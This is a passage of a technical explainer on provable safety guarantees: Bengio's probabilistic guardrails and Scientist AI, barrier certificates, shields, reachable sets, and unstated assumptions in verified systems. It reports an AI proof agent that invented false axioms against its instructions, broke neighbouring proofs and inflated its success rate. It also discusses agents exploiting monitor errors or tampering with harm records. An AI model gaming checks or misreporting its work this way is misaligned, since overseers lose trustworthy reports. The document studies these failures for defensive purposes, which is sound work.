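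The proof has to show that the true theory stays on the list. Bengio and colleagues consider 1 divided by the posterior of the true theory, a quantity that doesn't rise on average when that theory generates the data. By Ville's inequality, the chance that this quantity ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior. If the prior is 1 per cent and δ is 5 per cent, for example, this lower bound is 0.05 per cent. Because k is smaller than the lower bound, the guardrail keeps the true theory, and the highest risk on the list can't be lower than the true one.

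The theorem doesn't require the data to follow a fixed distribution. It still applies if the floor freezes in December, as long as the true theory includes the freezing and had enough prior weight from the start. For independent data from a fixed distribution, the paper also gives a simpler rule that uses only the theory with the highest product of posterior and predicted harm, which is "icy" in the example. That rule works after enough observations, but the theorem doesn't give the number.

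### When the true theory has no prior weight

If P(τ*) is zero, the theorem gives no bound, because k, the fraction that determines which theories to keep, would have to be less than zero, which is impossible. The guardrail still produces a number, but this is only the highest risk predicted by a set of wrong theories. If somebody has spilled oil on the floor and no theory allows for oil, the real risk may be far higher.

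More data may not help. The paper's appendix describes a fair coin and an observer who considers only two theories, one that the coin favours heads and one that it favours tails by the same amount. Suppose they put the chance of heads at 60 and 40 per cent. Whenever heads are ahead by 20, the observer considers the first theory about 3,300 times as likely as the second. With a fair coin, a lead of this size is quite normal after 400 tosses. Later tails will be ahead by as much, the observer will be just as confident of the second theory, and the switching will continue for ever.

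Including more theories makes it more likely that the true one is among them, but it gives each theory less weight. With a million equally weighted theories and δ = 5 per cent, k has to be below 0.00000005, so the guardrail keeps even very implausible theories, some of which will probably predict disaster whatever the vehicle does. If the priors are unequal, nobody knows how small k has to be, because that depends on the prior of the unknown true theory.

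Bengio and colleagues observed this caution in an experiment with a simulated slot machine. An agent chose among ten levers for up to 25 rounds, and the machine exploded if a payout was too high, so profit and safety conflicted. The guardrail had 1,024 equally weighted theories, so a 95 per cent guarantee would need k below about 0.00005. When k was close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, which kept explosions rare but left the agent earning little. When k was close to 1, it rarely intervened, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values of k, it performed about as well as a guardrail that used the average. The 1,024 theories always included the true one, so the experiment didn't test what happens when it is missing.

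It did show that limiting the risk of each action can still leave a high risk over the whole run. With a limit of 10 per cent per action, even a guardrail that knew the true theory allowed many explosions. An agent that takes 25 actions, each with a 10 per cent risk, has a 93 per cent chance of causing at least one explosion.

### What a monitor could notice

If the true theory is missing, bad predictions from the remaining theories can reveal that. In the coin example, one theory predicts 60 per cent heads and the other 40, while about half the tosses come up heads. A monitor could detect this mismatch within a few hundred tosses. But a theory can also predict everything correctly so far and be wrong about an action that nobody has tried, in which case an accident may be the first evidence of the error.

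Faulty records of harm are especially hard to handle. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that predicts harm with one that predicts *recorded* harm. While the recording works, the two make identical predictions, so no amount of data can separate them. If an accident then goes unrecorded, the data will favour the wrong theory. Their partial remedy is to count tampering with the records as harm. With a small enough k, the guardrail would probably still have the right theory on its list when an agent first tried to tamper, and could reject the attempt.

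The theorem also assumes exact posteriors, while a practical guardrail would have to estimate them with a neural network. The paper leaves open how to correct for the network's errors and how to stop an agent from learning to exploit them. Operators could check some of the network's estimates against slower, more thorough calculations, but an agent that looks for loopholes may exploit errors in the cases they don't check.

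### Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a system that could serve as such a guardrail. Their *Scientist AI* would explain and predict events without pursuing goals. One component would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. Before an AI agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm and block the action if it was too high. To build it, Yoshua Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

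A guardrail of this kind would be useless if it had goals of its own and understated risks to achieve them. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that the right training makes this very unlikely. They would label most texts as claims that somebody made, so that the system learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it. They would also never reward the system during training for what happens after it gives an answer.

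The paper then proves that, under certain assumptions, training has only a small chance of producing a dangerous predictor. Such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in the training pushes towards that. One assumption, which the paper argues for but does not prove, is that dangerous predictors are rare among those the training could produce.

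The 2024 theorem bounds the true probability of harm, provided that the true theory has enough prior weight. The 2026 result measures harm by the posterior, so it doesn't need this condition, but it doesn't bound the true probability or show that the posterior accounts for the relevant dangers. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) concludes that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. This may be right for the danger of hidden goals, but a perfectly honest predictor can still overlook a hazard such as oil on the floor, and the paper explicitly excludes honest mistakes due to a lack of data.

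The proposal is still at an early stage. The paper sets out requirements for labelling the texts but does not give a finished algorithm. LawZero has proposed experiments to test the assumptions. In July 2026 it announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia, which it plans to use to train and evaluate the core components at scale (LawZero, 2026).

Auditors could check some of the assumptions before anyone used the system, for example by examining the training records to see whether the results of earlier answers had influenced the training. During operation, people could compare the predictor's forecasts with what happened. If it gave many events a probability of 1 per cent and a tenth of them occurred, something would clearly be wrong. This comparison works for common mishaps, but a predictor that understated only the risk of rare catastrophes could have an excellent record until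 the first one happened.

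## Certified controllers and the conditions of their proofs

A Scientist AI would need a model of much of the world. Control engineers work with far smaller models, and they already prove safety properties of controllers for cars, drones and walking robots. Their methods include barrier certificates, control barrier functions, shields and reachable sets. Each rests on a theorem that states some assumptions as conditions and leaves others unstated.

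### Barrier certificates

Some systems behave partly at random, so a proof can only limit the probability of harm. A *barrier certificate* does this with a function B that gives every state of the system a number. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, list three conditions:

- B(x) is never negative.
- B(x) is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
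- B doesn't rise in expectation (the drift condition): E[B(next state) | x] ≤ B(x).

If all three hold, the chance of ever leaving the safe set is at most B(x₀), where x₀ is the starting state.

This follows from averaging B over many runs, each of which stops if it reaches an unsafe state. Because B doesn't rise in expectation, the average stays at or below B(x₀). B is at least 1 for every run that has ended in an unsafe state, and it is never negative. So if B(x₀) is 0.02, at most 2 per cent of the runs can have ended in an unsafe state.

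Suppose two parcels are waiting on a warehouse ramp. Every minute, the number of parcels rises by one with probability 0.4 or falls by one with probability 0.6. The shift ends when none are left. The unsafe state is ten parcels, which would block the emergency exit.

This example is small enough to calculate the exact risk and use it as the certificate. Let B(x) be the chance that the number reaches 10 before 0, starting from x. Then B(0) = 0, B(10) = 1, and in between

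B(x) = 0.4 · B(x + 1) + 0.6 · B(x − 1)

because the next minute leads to either x + 1 or x − 1. Rearranging gives

B(x + 1) − B(x) = 1.5 · (B(x) − B(x − 1))

so each additional parcel raises the risk by 1.5 times as much as the one before. If the first parcel raises it by 1 unit, the second raises it by 1.5 units, the third by 2.25, and all ten together by 113.3 units, which must equal a probability of 1. The two parcels on the ramp account for 2.5 units, so the risk is 2.5/113.3, or about 2.2 per cent. As a formula, the certificate is

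B(x) = (1.5ˣ − 1) / (1.5¹⁰ − 1)

The same calculation works for other probabilities:

| Probability of a rise | Each parcel's effect relative to the previous one | First two parcels (units) | All ten parcels (units) | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 113.3 | 2.2% |
| 0.50 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 20% |
| 0.55 | 0.82 | 1.82 | 4.76 | 38% |

If the real probability is 0.5 instead of 0.4, the drift condition is false for the real ramp, and the real risk is nine times the certified risk. With two parcels waiting, the expected value of B after the next minute is 2.5 per cent instead of 2.2. Cao and colleagues have built a statistical monitor to detect such small differences.

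The certificate also assumes that the probability is the same every minute, whatever happened before. If lorries deliver parcels in bursts, the long-run average may still be 0.4, but the risk could be much higher.

For most systems, nobody can calculate the exact risk. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) describes certificates as a way to bound the risk without an exhaustive computation. For the ramp, the simpler function 1.5ˣ⁻¹⁰ also meets all three conditions, but it only shows that the risk is at most 3.9 per cent.

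*Formal Synthesis of Stochastic Systems via Control Barrier Certificates* (Jagtap, Soudjani and Zamani, 2019) uses a weaker drift condition that lets B rise by up to c per step in expectation. The risk within T steps is then at most B(x₀) + cT. For a ramp where the number rises with probability 0.55, B(x) = x/10 works with c = 0.01. The bound is 30 per cent for ten minutes, but after eighty it reaches 100 per cent and is useless. Jagtap and colleagues also point out that a certificate may not exist, and that no algorithm is guaranteed to find one even if it does. A failed search is therefore not evidence that a system is dangerous.

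### Control barrier functions

A barrier certificate covers a controller whose behaviour is already fixed. A *control barrier function* instead limits what any controller may do at each moment. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, consider systems of the form

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

where x is the state, ẋ its rate of change and u the control input. The designer chooses a function h that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. It is a control barrier function if every state has an available input u for which

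ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The condition lets h fall quickly when the system is far from the edge of the safe set, more slowly near the edge, and not at all on it. If the system starts inside the safe set and its controller always meets the condition without changing its output too abruptly, the system stays inside.

For the vehicle that has to stop in front of an obstacle, h can be the margin d − v²/(2b), where d is the distance and b the braking rate. If the vehicle accelerates at a rate a, which is negative when it brakes, the margin changes at the rate −v(1 + a/b). Take the simple choice α(h) = h, with time in seconds. At 10 m/s and with b = 6 m/s², the condition becomes

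a ≤ 6 · (h/10 − 1)

When the obstacle is 18.3 m away, the vehicle may hold its speed but not accelerate. It must brake at a minimum of 3 m/s² at 13.3 m and 5.4 m/s² at 9.3 m. If the floor is actually wet and limits braking to 3 m/s², the margin at 9.3 m shrinks at 5 m/s, but the condition allows only 1 m/s.

Engineers usually apply the condition through a filter. The filter takes the input that some other controller wants and finds the closest input that meets the condition. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) writes the filter as

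minimise ‖u − u_wanted‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −αh(x)

where α is now just a positive number. The other controller can be a neural network that nobody has verified, because the proof only needs the filter's output.

Ames and colleagues also note that if noise or a modelling error pushes the system out of the safe set, a controller that satisfies the condition will bring it back. This helps if the designer has placed the boundary of that set well before the point of harm, but not if the boundary is a physical obstacle such as a wall.

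Their basic filter puts no limit on u, but real motors and brakes have limits. One remedy is to choose an evasive manoeuvre in advance and define h as the smallest distance to the obstacle during that manoeuvre. For full braking, this gives d − v²/(2b), the same margin as before. The filter may still have to meet several demands at once. In *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) note that there may be no input that satisfies both the safety condition and the actuator limits, and they derive tests that rule this out for certain linear systems.

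Tests can miss a violated actuator assumption. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) takes a published barrier function for an upright pendulum and adds a limit on the control input, which makes the function invalid. The pendulum still stayed safe in all 20 simulations, which started near the edge of the function's safe set and used disturbances chosen to be as bad as possible for the filter based on that function.

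### Shields

A *shield* is a filter that blocks actions that are unsafe according to a model. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) designed shields for agents that learn by trial and error. Their shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one.

In the paper's main example, an agent controls the inflow valve of a hot-water tank and tries to save energy. The 100-litre tank must never overflow or run dry. While the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out whether the valve is open or closed. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds.

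The designers turn these facts into a game with 602 states. The system chooses the valve setting, and the environment chooses any flow within the stated limits. A program then finds the states from which the system can always avoid losing, and the shield permits only actions that lead to those states. The shield doesn't let the agent open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the level could then rise by six litres within three seconds and reach 100.

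The proof covers every agent, however complicated, but only in environments that conform to the model. Suppose a surge in mains pressure raises the inflow to 4 litres per second. If the agent opens the valve when the tank holds 93 litres, three seconds of this flow would bring the level to 105 litres, and the tank would overflow.

An observation that contradicts the model ends the shield's protection, unless designers add an alarm and a fallback. Alshiekh and colleagues require the shield to work only where the model is right, so they count such contradictions as wins for the system. In the game for their tank example, they merge these cases into a "paradise state" from which the system always wins, so the shield no longer has to block any action.

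Many newer shields use probabilities. The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates a model from a simulated environment, computes the risk of every action in every state and blocks actions according to a chosen threshold. A threshold for each action isn't a complete guarantee because, as *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, an agent may still reach a state where the guarantee no longer holds.

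### Reachable sets

A *reachable set* contains every state the system could be in at a given time, for any starting state and disturbances the model allows. Suppose the vehicle brakes from 10 m/s at an unknown rate between 3 and 6 m/s². After one second, its speed is between 4 and 7 m/s and it has covered between 7 and 8.5 m. If the obstacle was 9 m away, the vehicle can't have hit it yet. But after two seconds the vehicle could have covered 14 m, so the verifier can't approve this manoeuvre.

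Engineers can also work backwards from failure. Oh and colleagues define the largest robust safe set as all states from which some controller can avoid failure for ever, whatever the disturbance does. They describe it with a function V:

V(x) = min { g(x), max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) }

Here g(x) measures how far the system is from failure now, and f(x, u, d) is the next state after input u and disturbance d. The controller picks the best input, and the disturbance is then the worst one possible given that input. V(x) is therefore the greatest distance from failure that the controller can guarantee to maintain from now on, and the safe set consists of all states where V(x) ≥ 0.

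The guarantee holds only if the disturbance stays within a fixed set. Oh and colleagues use this set and the equations of motion to help specify the operational design domain, so the guarantee no longer applies if the robot is pushed harder than the model allows.

Calculating V exactly usually requires a grid of states. With 100 values for each variable, a two-variable pendulum needs 10,000 grid points, but a 36-variable walking robot would need 10⁷², so engineers have to approximate V.

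### Conditions inside and outside the proofs

In the table, "condition" means that the basic theorem uses the assumption explicitly, and "outside" means that it takes the assumption for granted.

| Assumption | Barrier certificate | Control barrier function | Shield | Reachable set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Condition: the expected value of B | Condition: f and g | Condition: the moves in the game | Condition: the function f |
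| Disturbance bound | Condition: the probabilities of the noise | Outside, except in robust versions | Condition: the range of flows | Condition: the set of disturbances |
| State estimate | Outside | Outside, except in special versions | Outside | Outside |
| Starting set | Condition: the value B(x₀) | Condition: h(x₀) ≥ 0 | Condition: the system can still win | Condition: V(x₀) ≥ 0 |
| Actuator limits | Condition, if the model includes them | Condition in the definition, but the basic filter omits it | Condition: the list of actions | Condition: the set of inputs |
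| Timing | Outside | Outside, except in special versions | Outside | Outside |
| Correctness of the abstraction | Outside | Outside | Stated as an assumption, but not proved | Outside |

A proof's condition can be false in reality, but it often includes a number that somebody can measure. *Robust Dynamic Safety Margins are Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) includes several such conditions in its problem statement, where the task is to keep a system within its limits despite any disturbance from a bounded set. The system must start in an admissible state, and the controller can use only inputs the actuators can deliver.

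Sensors and timing are easier to overlook, because x in these theorems is the true state. If the tank's gauge reads 93 litres when the level is 95, the shield may let the agent open the valve, and three seconds later the level could be 101. Even with a perfect gauge, a valve that closes one second late can cause the same overflow.

Designers can account for such errors in the proof. If the vehicle's sensors may be wrong by 0.5 m in distance and 0.5 m/s in speed, then at a measured 10 m/s the true margin could be up to 1.4 m smaller than the calculated one, and the controller can subtract this amount. *A Recursive CBF Framework for Safety under State Uncertainty* (2026) is part of the research on barrier functions for uncertain states. For timing, the survey *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (2023) cites separate results on controllers that act only at intervals and on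 delayed inputs. The term vT in the vehicle's original formula also accounts for timing.

Delgrange criticises shields and learned certificates because they require an accurate model of everything relevant to safety, require fully known dynamics, or don't scale to large problems.

### Robust versions and their price

A robust proof covers every model in an uncertainty set, not just one. Suppose the warehouse manager knows only that the probability of another parcel is at most 0.45. A certificate calculated for 0.45 also holds for every lower probability, because B increases with the number of parcels and fewer arrivals can only lower its expected value. This certificate bounds the risk at 7.7 per cent. If the probability may be as high as 0.5, the bound rises to 20 per cent. The true risk may still be only 2.2 per cent, so the manager might close an acceptable ramp.

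More data can narrow the range. If the manager counts 40 rises in 100 minutes, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval extends to just over 0.50, and the certified risk is about 21 per cent. With 4,000 rises in 10,000 minutes, the interval extends to about 0.41, and the certified risk is 2.9 per cent.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build shields from intervals of this kind. Their shield keeps a budget for the probability of breaking the safety rule, and permits a choice of actions only if the worst-case risk afterwards fits within the remaining budget. This limits the risk of the whole run, not only of each action.

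They tested the method on two versions of each of three simulated tasks: media streaming, a grid world with bombs, and Pacman. They drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state-action pair and set the overall confidence at 95 per cent. The robust shields met the required probability of safety in the tests. Shields that used the single most likely estimate of each probability often missed it when the number of samples was small or moderate, although their agents frequently earned high rewards.

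The tradeoff was lower rewards for the robust shields when data were scarce. In a slippery version of Pacman, the smallest samples left so much uncertainty that no shield could meet the required level of safety. As the samples grew, the rewards approached those of a shield that knew the true probabilities. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, averaged over three training runs, so the theorem is better evidence for the robust shields than the measured safety rates are.

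The samples came from a simulator of the same task, so the 95 per cent figure doesn't cover differences between the simulator and reality. No number of samples alone can show that an event never happens, so the researchers also supplied, as an assumption, either a list of all possible transitions or a minimum probability for each transition that can occur. A hazard rarer than that minimum might never appear in the model.

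The intervals must also all be correct at the same time. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) handles this by adding up their chances of being wrong. If a model has 1,000 uncertain transitions and the total chance may be at most 5 per cent, each interval may have only a 0.005 per cent chance of being wrong, which makes every interval wider.

Robust control barrier functions require the barrier condition to hold for the worst disturbance in the set. Suppose a current may push a boat towards a quay at up to 0.5 m/s. With h as the distance to the quay and α(h) = h as before, the boat's own speed towards the quay may be at most h − 0.5. The boat has to behave as if the quay were half a metre closer, even when there is no current. *Model-Free Based Computations of Recursive Control Barrier Function* (2026) derives the same kind of shift for a general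 model error, so its filter intervenes earlier.

Some methods predict what would happen if a backup controller took over, and these predictions can also be wrong. In *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions*, Daş, van Wijk and colleagues (2026) calculate how far errors in the estimated parameters could shift the prediction and tighten the safety condition accordingly.

Learning during operation can recover some of the lost performance. The adaptive method in *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) provably permits every input that the robust method permits. It also outperformed robust methods in simulated tests, including one in which a drone flew through a narrow gate in an unknown crosswind. But its reduced caution depends on another assumption about sensors, that they measure how fast the state is changing to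 within a bounded error.

### Learned certificates

For systems too large for an exact calculation, researchers can train neural networks to approximate V. Oh and colleagues did this for a simulated four-legged robot with 36 state variables. A second network learned to push the robot with up to 50 newtons of force wherever it would do the most harm. The robot failed if any monitored corner of its torso came within 10 cm of the ground.

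In 50 trials of each control method, the robot stayed safe in 16 per cent without a filter and in 38 per cent with a filter that intervened only at the last moment. The new filter, which makes smaller corrections earlier, kept the robot safe in all 50.

The theorems for an exact V cover late interventions as well as early ones, so in theory both filters should have worked every time, provided the robot started in the safe set. According to Oh and colleagues, the late filter did badly because it left no margin for the neural network's errors. Both filters relied on the false assumption that the learned V was accurate, but only the early filter tolerated the errors.

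The perfect score isn't a proof either. If the robot failed in 5 per cent of such trials, it would still have about an 8 per cent chance of completing 50 without a failure. The trials also used one trained opponent, and a better one might find a push that makes the robot fail. As Oh and colleagues acknowledge, their neural filter can't rely directly on the theorems for the exact V. They suggest checking it afterwards with statistical tests, or during operation with simulations that run faster than real time.

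## Which assumptions published guarantees state and which they omit

The basic theorems about certified controllers implicitly assume accurate sensors and punctual timing, so anyone who relies on the theorems has to state those assumptions separately. Li and colleagues examined which assumptions researchers state in 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 about cars, robots and other computer-controlled physical systems. Of these papers, 43 are on verification, 36 on control and 25 on runtime assurance, which means checking and correcting a system while it operates.

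The study collected passages in which a paper claimed a guarantee, gave a condition for it or described what would happen if the condition failed. This produced 321 guarantees and 423 assumptions. The study gave each assumption one or more of 14 tags, such as "sensing" or "timing", and sorted the tags into four categories. A deadline for a camera system, for example, counts under both timing and perception. The assumptions received 637 tags in total, and the percentages are shares of these tags.

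| Category | Share of tags | What it covers | Example for the braking vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling | 53.8% | The form of the model, its fit with reality, properties of neural networks | Braking reduces the speed at a constant rate |
| External constraints | 19.0% | Surroundings, people, faults, outside tools such as simulators | The obstacle stays where it is |
| Physical | 18.7% | Physics, actuators, timing, the starting state | The controller runs at least every 0.1 s |
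| Sensing and perception | 8.5% | Sensors and the software that interprets their data | The distance reading is correct |

Sensing and perception received only about 54 tags, so at least about 50 of the 104 papers have none. Some of those papers may describe their sensors as part of a larger model, which Li and colleagues would have tagged as modelling.

### Gaps in the stated assumptions

Safety is the most common kind of guarantee, with 27 per cent of the guarantee tags. Perception makes up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than of those behind performance claims, which is surprising because a car can't brake for a pedestrian its camera has missed. Li and colleagues recommend stating limits on sensor noise, delays and lost measurements, and the minimum rate at which the system must detect objects that matter for safety. They praise a proof that assumes at most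 k of any m consecutive measurements are lost, a condition that a program can check by counting.

Published guarantees also rarely state assumptions about neural networks, although many of the systems they cover contain a network. Researchers usually treat the network as a generic part of the model, for example as a smooth function, which makes it hard to tell whether the network was responsible if the guarantee fails. Li and colleagues ask for figures such as a bound on how much the network's output can change when its input changes slightly.

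Even a precise guarantee about a network can omit assumptions about the computer that runs it. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out that verifiers prove bounds on a network's exact output, but real computers round numbers, so the actual output can depend on the order of operations. They built networks that detect and exploit these details, and the networks misled every verifier they tested. Because they designed the networks to mislead verifiers, the result is better evidence about sabotage than about accidental errors.

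Many safety claims hold only from certain starting states, and often no broader guarantee is possible. For example, no controller can prevent a crash if a vehicle starts 5 m from a wall at 10 m/s and needs 8.3 m to brake. Li and colleagues consider this restriction a gap, because users may assume that a guarantee holds everywhere, and two "robust" methods may cover entirely different situations. Whether or not a broader guarantee is possible, researchers should follow their recommendation to report the shape and size of the starting set and how the result changes with its size.

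Finally, researchers seldom express uncertainty as probability. Li and colleagues recorded which elements each assumption would need if someone wrote it as a formula, and probability, distributions and statistics made up only 14.1 per cent of them. Fixed bounds are more common. "The crosswind never exceeds 10 m/s" is easy to use in a proof, but it doesn't tell a reader how often the wind is likely to exceed that speed. For systems that depend on random data, they suggest a statement of the form

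Pr_data[ Pr_run[safe] ≥ 1 − ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

With ε = 1 per cent and δ = 5 per cent, this means that if the designers repeated the data collection many times, at least 95 per cent of the resulting systems would be safe on at least 99 per cent of their runs. This holds only if the runs follow the distribution that the formula assumes.

The survey's percentages don't measure risk. An assumption that almost never fails counts as much as one that fails every week, and a paper may need ten conditions to describe its dynamics but only one for its sensors. The tags also depend on judgement. Li and colleagues warn that "system abstraction", which accounts for 35.5 per cent of the tags, may include assumptions that belonged under other tags.

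The sample includes only papers that matched fixed keywords and gave explicit guarantees, so it probably over-represents modelling and verification. It also excludes research on security, real-time scheduling and interaction with people, which partly explains the low figures for those subjects. Engineers may also document assumptions that a conference paper has no room for.

### Sixteen bugs in verified systems

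Counting assumptions in papers can't show whether the missing ones cause failures. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) looked for failures directly in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes that keep copies of data on several servers. All three had machine-checked proofs.

Over more than eight months, the team read the code and specifications, wrote tests, and disturbed the network and file system to see what would happen. They found 16 bugs. The developers confirmed every problem the team reported but disputed whether one was a bug.

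Eleven of the bugs were in the *shim layer*, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the rest of the computer. In each case, the verified part relied on something that the shim layer or the software beneath it didn't provide. Nine of the bugs could make servers crash or hang. For example, Verdi's server assumed that one read from the network would return a client's whole request, so it crashed when the operating system delivered a request in pieces. Verdi also assumed that every entry in its log on disk was complete. If a server crashed while writing an entry, it would crash again each time it tried to restart.

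Three more bugs were in the verification tools. IronFleet's build program stopped reading the verifier's report at the line giving the number of errors. If the underlying prover crashed, the crash message appeared after that line, so the build program missed it and accepted any code. The prover supplied with IronFleet did crash, because it came with incompatible libraries.

The remaining two bugs were in specifications. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet so that the server no longer filtered out repeated requests and could carry out the same request twice. The altered program still passed verification because the specification didn't require the filter.

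The proofs covered the protocols by which the servers agree on their data. These protocols are notoriously hard to implement, but Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in them. In four widely used or mature systems without such proofs, users and developers had reported 12 protocol bugs within a year. The two groups differ too much in size and features for a fair comparison of bug counts, as the researchers acknowledge, and three prototypes are a small sample. Still, the proofs seem to have worked where they applied. The team also built a testing toolkit that duplicates packets, interrupts disk writes and imitates operating system errors. It automatically detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

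In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries with verified components. Nine were in unverified code, including a byte-order mistake that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in specifications and proofs, and included a wrong constant and a false proof. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in a verified library from Amazon, but Amazon and the developers of the first two libraries differed in how clearly they documented what their proofs covered. Writing on behalf of those developers in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) agreed that such documentation has to be precise and announced that they had begun to revise theirs.

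### When AI writes the proofs

An AI system that writes a proof may also add assumptions to it. In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent fill in 1,178 missing proofs for a cryptographic library that Signal uses. An early version reported success on 97.1 per cent of the library's proof obligations. An audit then found that 11 of its proofs rested on axioms, statements the verifier accepts without proof, that the agent had invented. Ten of the 11 were false for some inputs. In five other cases, the agent had broken proofs in neighbouring parts of the library.

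The agent's instructions prohibited both. A program enforced only one rule, that the agent must not change the specification it was proving, and this rule held in all 451 rounds. Sun and colleagues therefore added automatic checks for the other rules. In a fresh session, the same model proved corrected versions of all 11 statements for $45, so the agent had invented axioms for things it could prove. The improved system later wrote the library's internal specifications and proofs in 11.4 hours, given fixed top-level specifications and a set of trusted facts. The original developers had needed three people and five months.

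*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on kirancodes.me, describes a test of a compression program that ten AI agents had written and verified in Lean. Another AI agent attacked the program with 105 million test runs and found no memory errors in the program's own code. It did find a memory error in Lean's runtime, which every compiled Lean program depends on, and a way to crash the program's archive reader, which nobody had verified.

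If AI also writes the specification, the specification may be too weak. The guarantee then promises too little, even if every assumption is true and the guarantee holds in reality. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that calculates how many rungs someone must add to a ladder so that no step is too high. The program's specification requires only that the answer not be negative, so a program that always answers zero also passes.

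Silva and colleagues tested 3,910 verified routines from two benchmarks for AI tools. For 3,323 of them (85 per cent), they showed that a second program with different results met the same specification. Some tasks have several acceptable answers, so this isn't always a defect. But in one group of routines, 70 per cent of the specifications the benchmark had labelled strong turned out to be weak.

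Success rates for AI-written proofs can therefore be misleading. In one set-up in *Verified but Vacuous* (2026), the verifier accepted 99.1 per cent of the AI's programs, but only 1.9 per cent had a proof tied to a separately defined specification. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) reports that an AI that sees faulty code while writing the specification may also copy the fault into the specification; the code then passes verification.

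People also make mistakes in specifications. *IronSpec* (2024) used testing to find ten specification bugs in six real verified systems, with at least one in each. In *Vero* (2026), Ye, Lou and colleagues manually reviewed every specification in their benchmark. They then let AI agents submit formal proofs that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the reference code was wrong, and these proofs exposed several errors that the reviewers had missed.

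### False, unstated or too vague

Some of these failures involve assumptions that were stated but false. Chapar's proof explicitly assumes a network that neither loses nor duplicates messages, but its servers used UDP, which allows both. A duplicated message could overwrite a newer value with an older one, so a user could see a reply but not the request it answered. When Fonseca and colleagues reported this, the developers replied that the guarantee holds if the stated network conditions do. They were right about the proof, and because the condition was written down, it was clear what to repair.

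A machine-checked proof can rest on a false assumption and still disclose it. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a very short "proof" that Lean accepted. The proof used an option that lets compiled code settle a step, and for one text operation the compiled code disagreed with Lean's logical definition. That contradiction makes any statement provable. Lean can list the axioms behind a proof, and here the list contained an extra entry for the compiler, which would have shown a reader who checked it where to look for the problem.

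Verdi's proofs relied on an unstated assumption that the computer would have enough stack memory. When one server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, another server trying to help it catch up ran out of stack memory and crashed. The crash occurred in code generated from a verified program.

*Modeling and Integrating Physical Environment Assumptions in Medical Cyber-Physical System Design* (Fu, Guo and colleagues) describes a medical ventilator that its maker recalled in 2015 because the battery could run out without an alarm. The paper attributes this to an unstated assumption that the room would be at normal temperature. The ventilator was supposed to raise an alarm when 30 to 35 minutes of power remained, but it calculated the remaining time from a fixed battery capacity. By the paper's formula, a battery that lasts 60 minutes in a warm room lasts only 36 minutes at 5 °C, so the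 alarm would come with 6 to 11 minutes left.

Other assumptions are stated, but too vaguely to be proved false, like the statements about a reasonably behaved environment that Li and colleagues left out of their survey. Suppose the braking vehicle's manual requires a floor with "adequate grip". If the vehicle hits a wall, its maker can always reply that the grip was inadequate, so the guarantee promises only that the vehicle will stop on floors where it can stop.

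The guarantee itself can also be vague. IronFleet's developers claimed their system was *linearizable*, which means roughly that it behaves like a single server handling one request at a time. Fonseca and colleagues took this to include carrying out each request only once, but the developers didn't, and they added a comment to the code explaining what the specification leaves out.

Fu and colleagues specify the capacity of the ventilator's battery for each range of temperatures, with full capacity between 15 and 35 °C. Hospital staff can check with a thermometer which range applies. Writing "normal room temperature" would have made the assumption explicit but vague.

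## Writing an assumption so that a running system can check it

Many assumptions are vague at first, such as "normal room temperature" or "the camera works well". Before a program can test one while the system runs, somebody has to rewrite it to specify a quantity, a bound, a time window and a sensor.

### From "the camera works well" to a test

Suppose the braking vehicle measures its distance to the obstacle with a camera that takes ten readings a second.

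| Version of the assumption | Remaining problem |
|---|---|
| The camera works well. | Nothing would count as a violation. |
| The camera measures the distance to the obstacle correctly. | Every measurement is slightly off, so this is always false. |
| Every reading is within 0.5 m of the true distance. | A single harmless glitch makes it false. |
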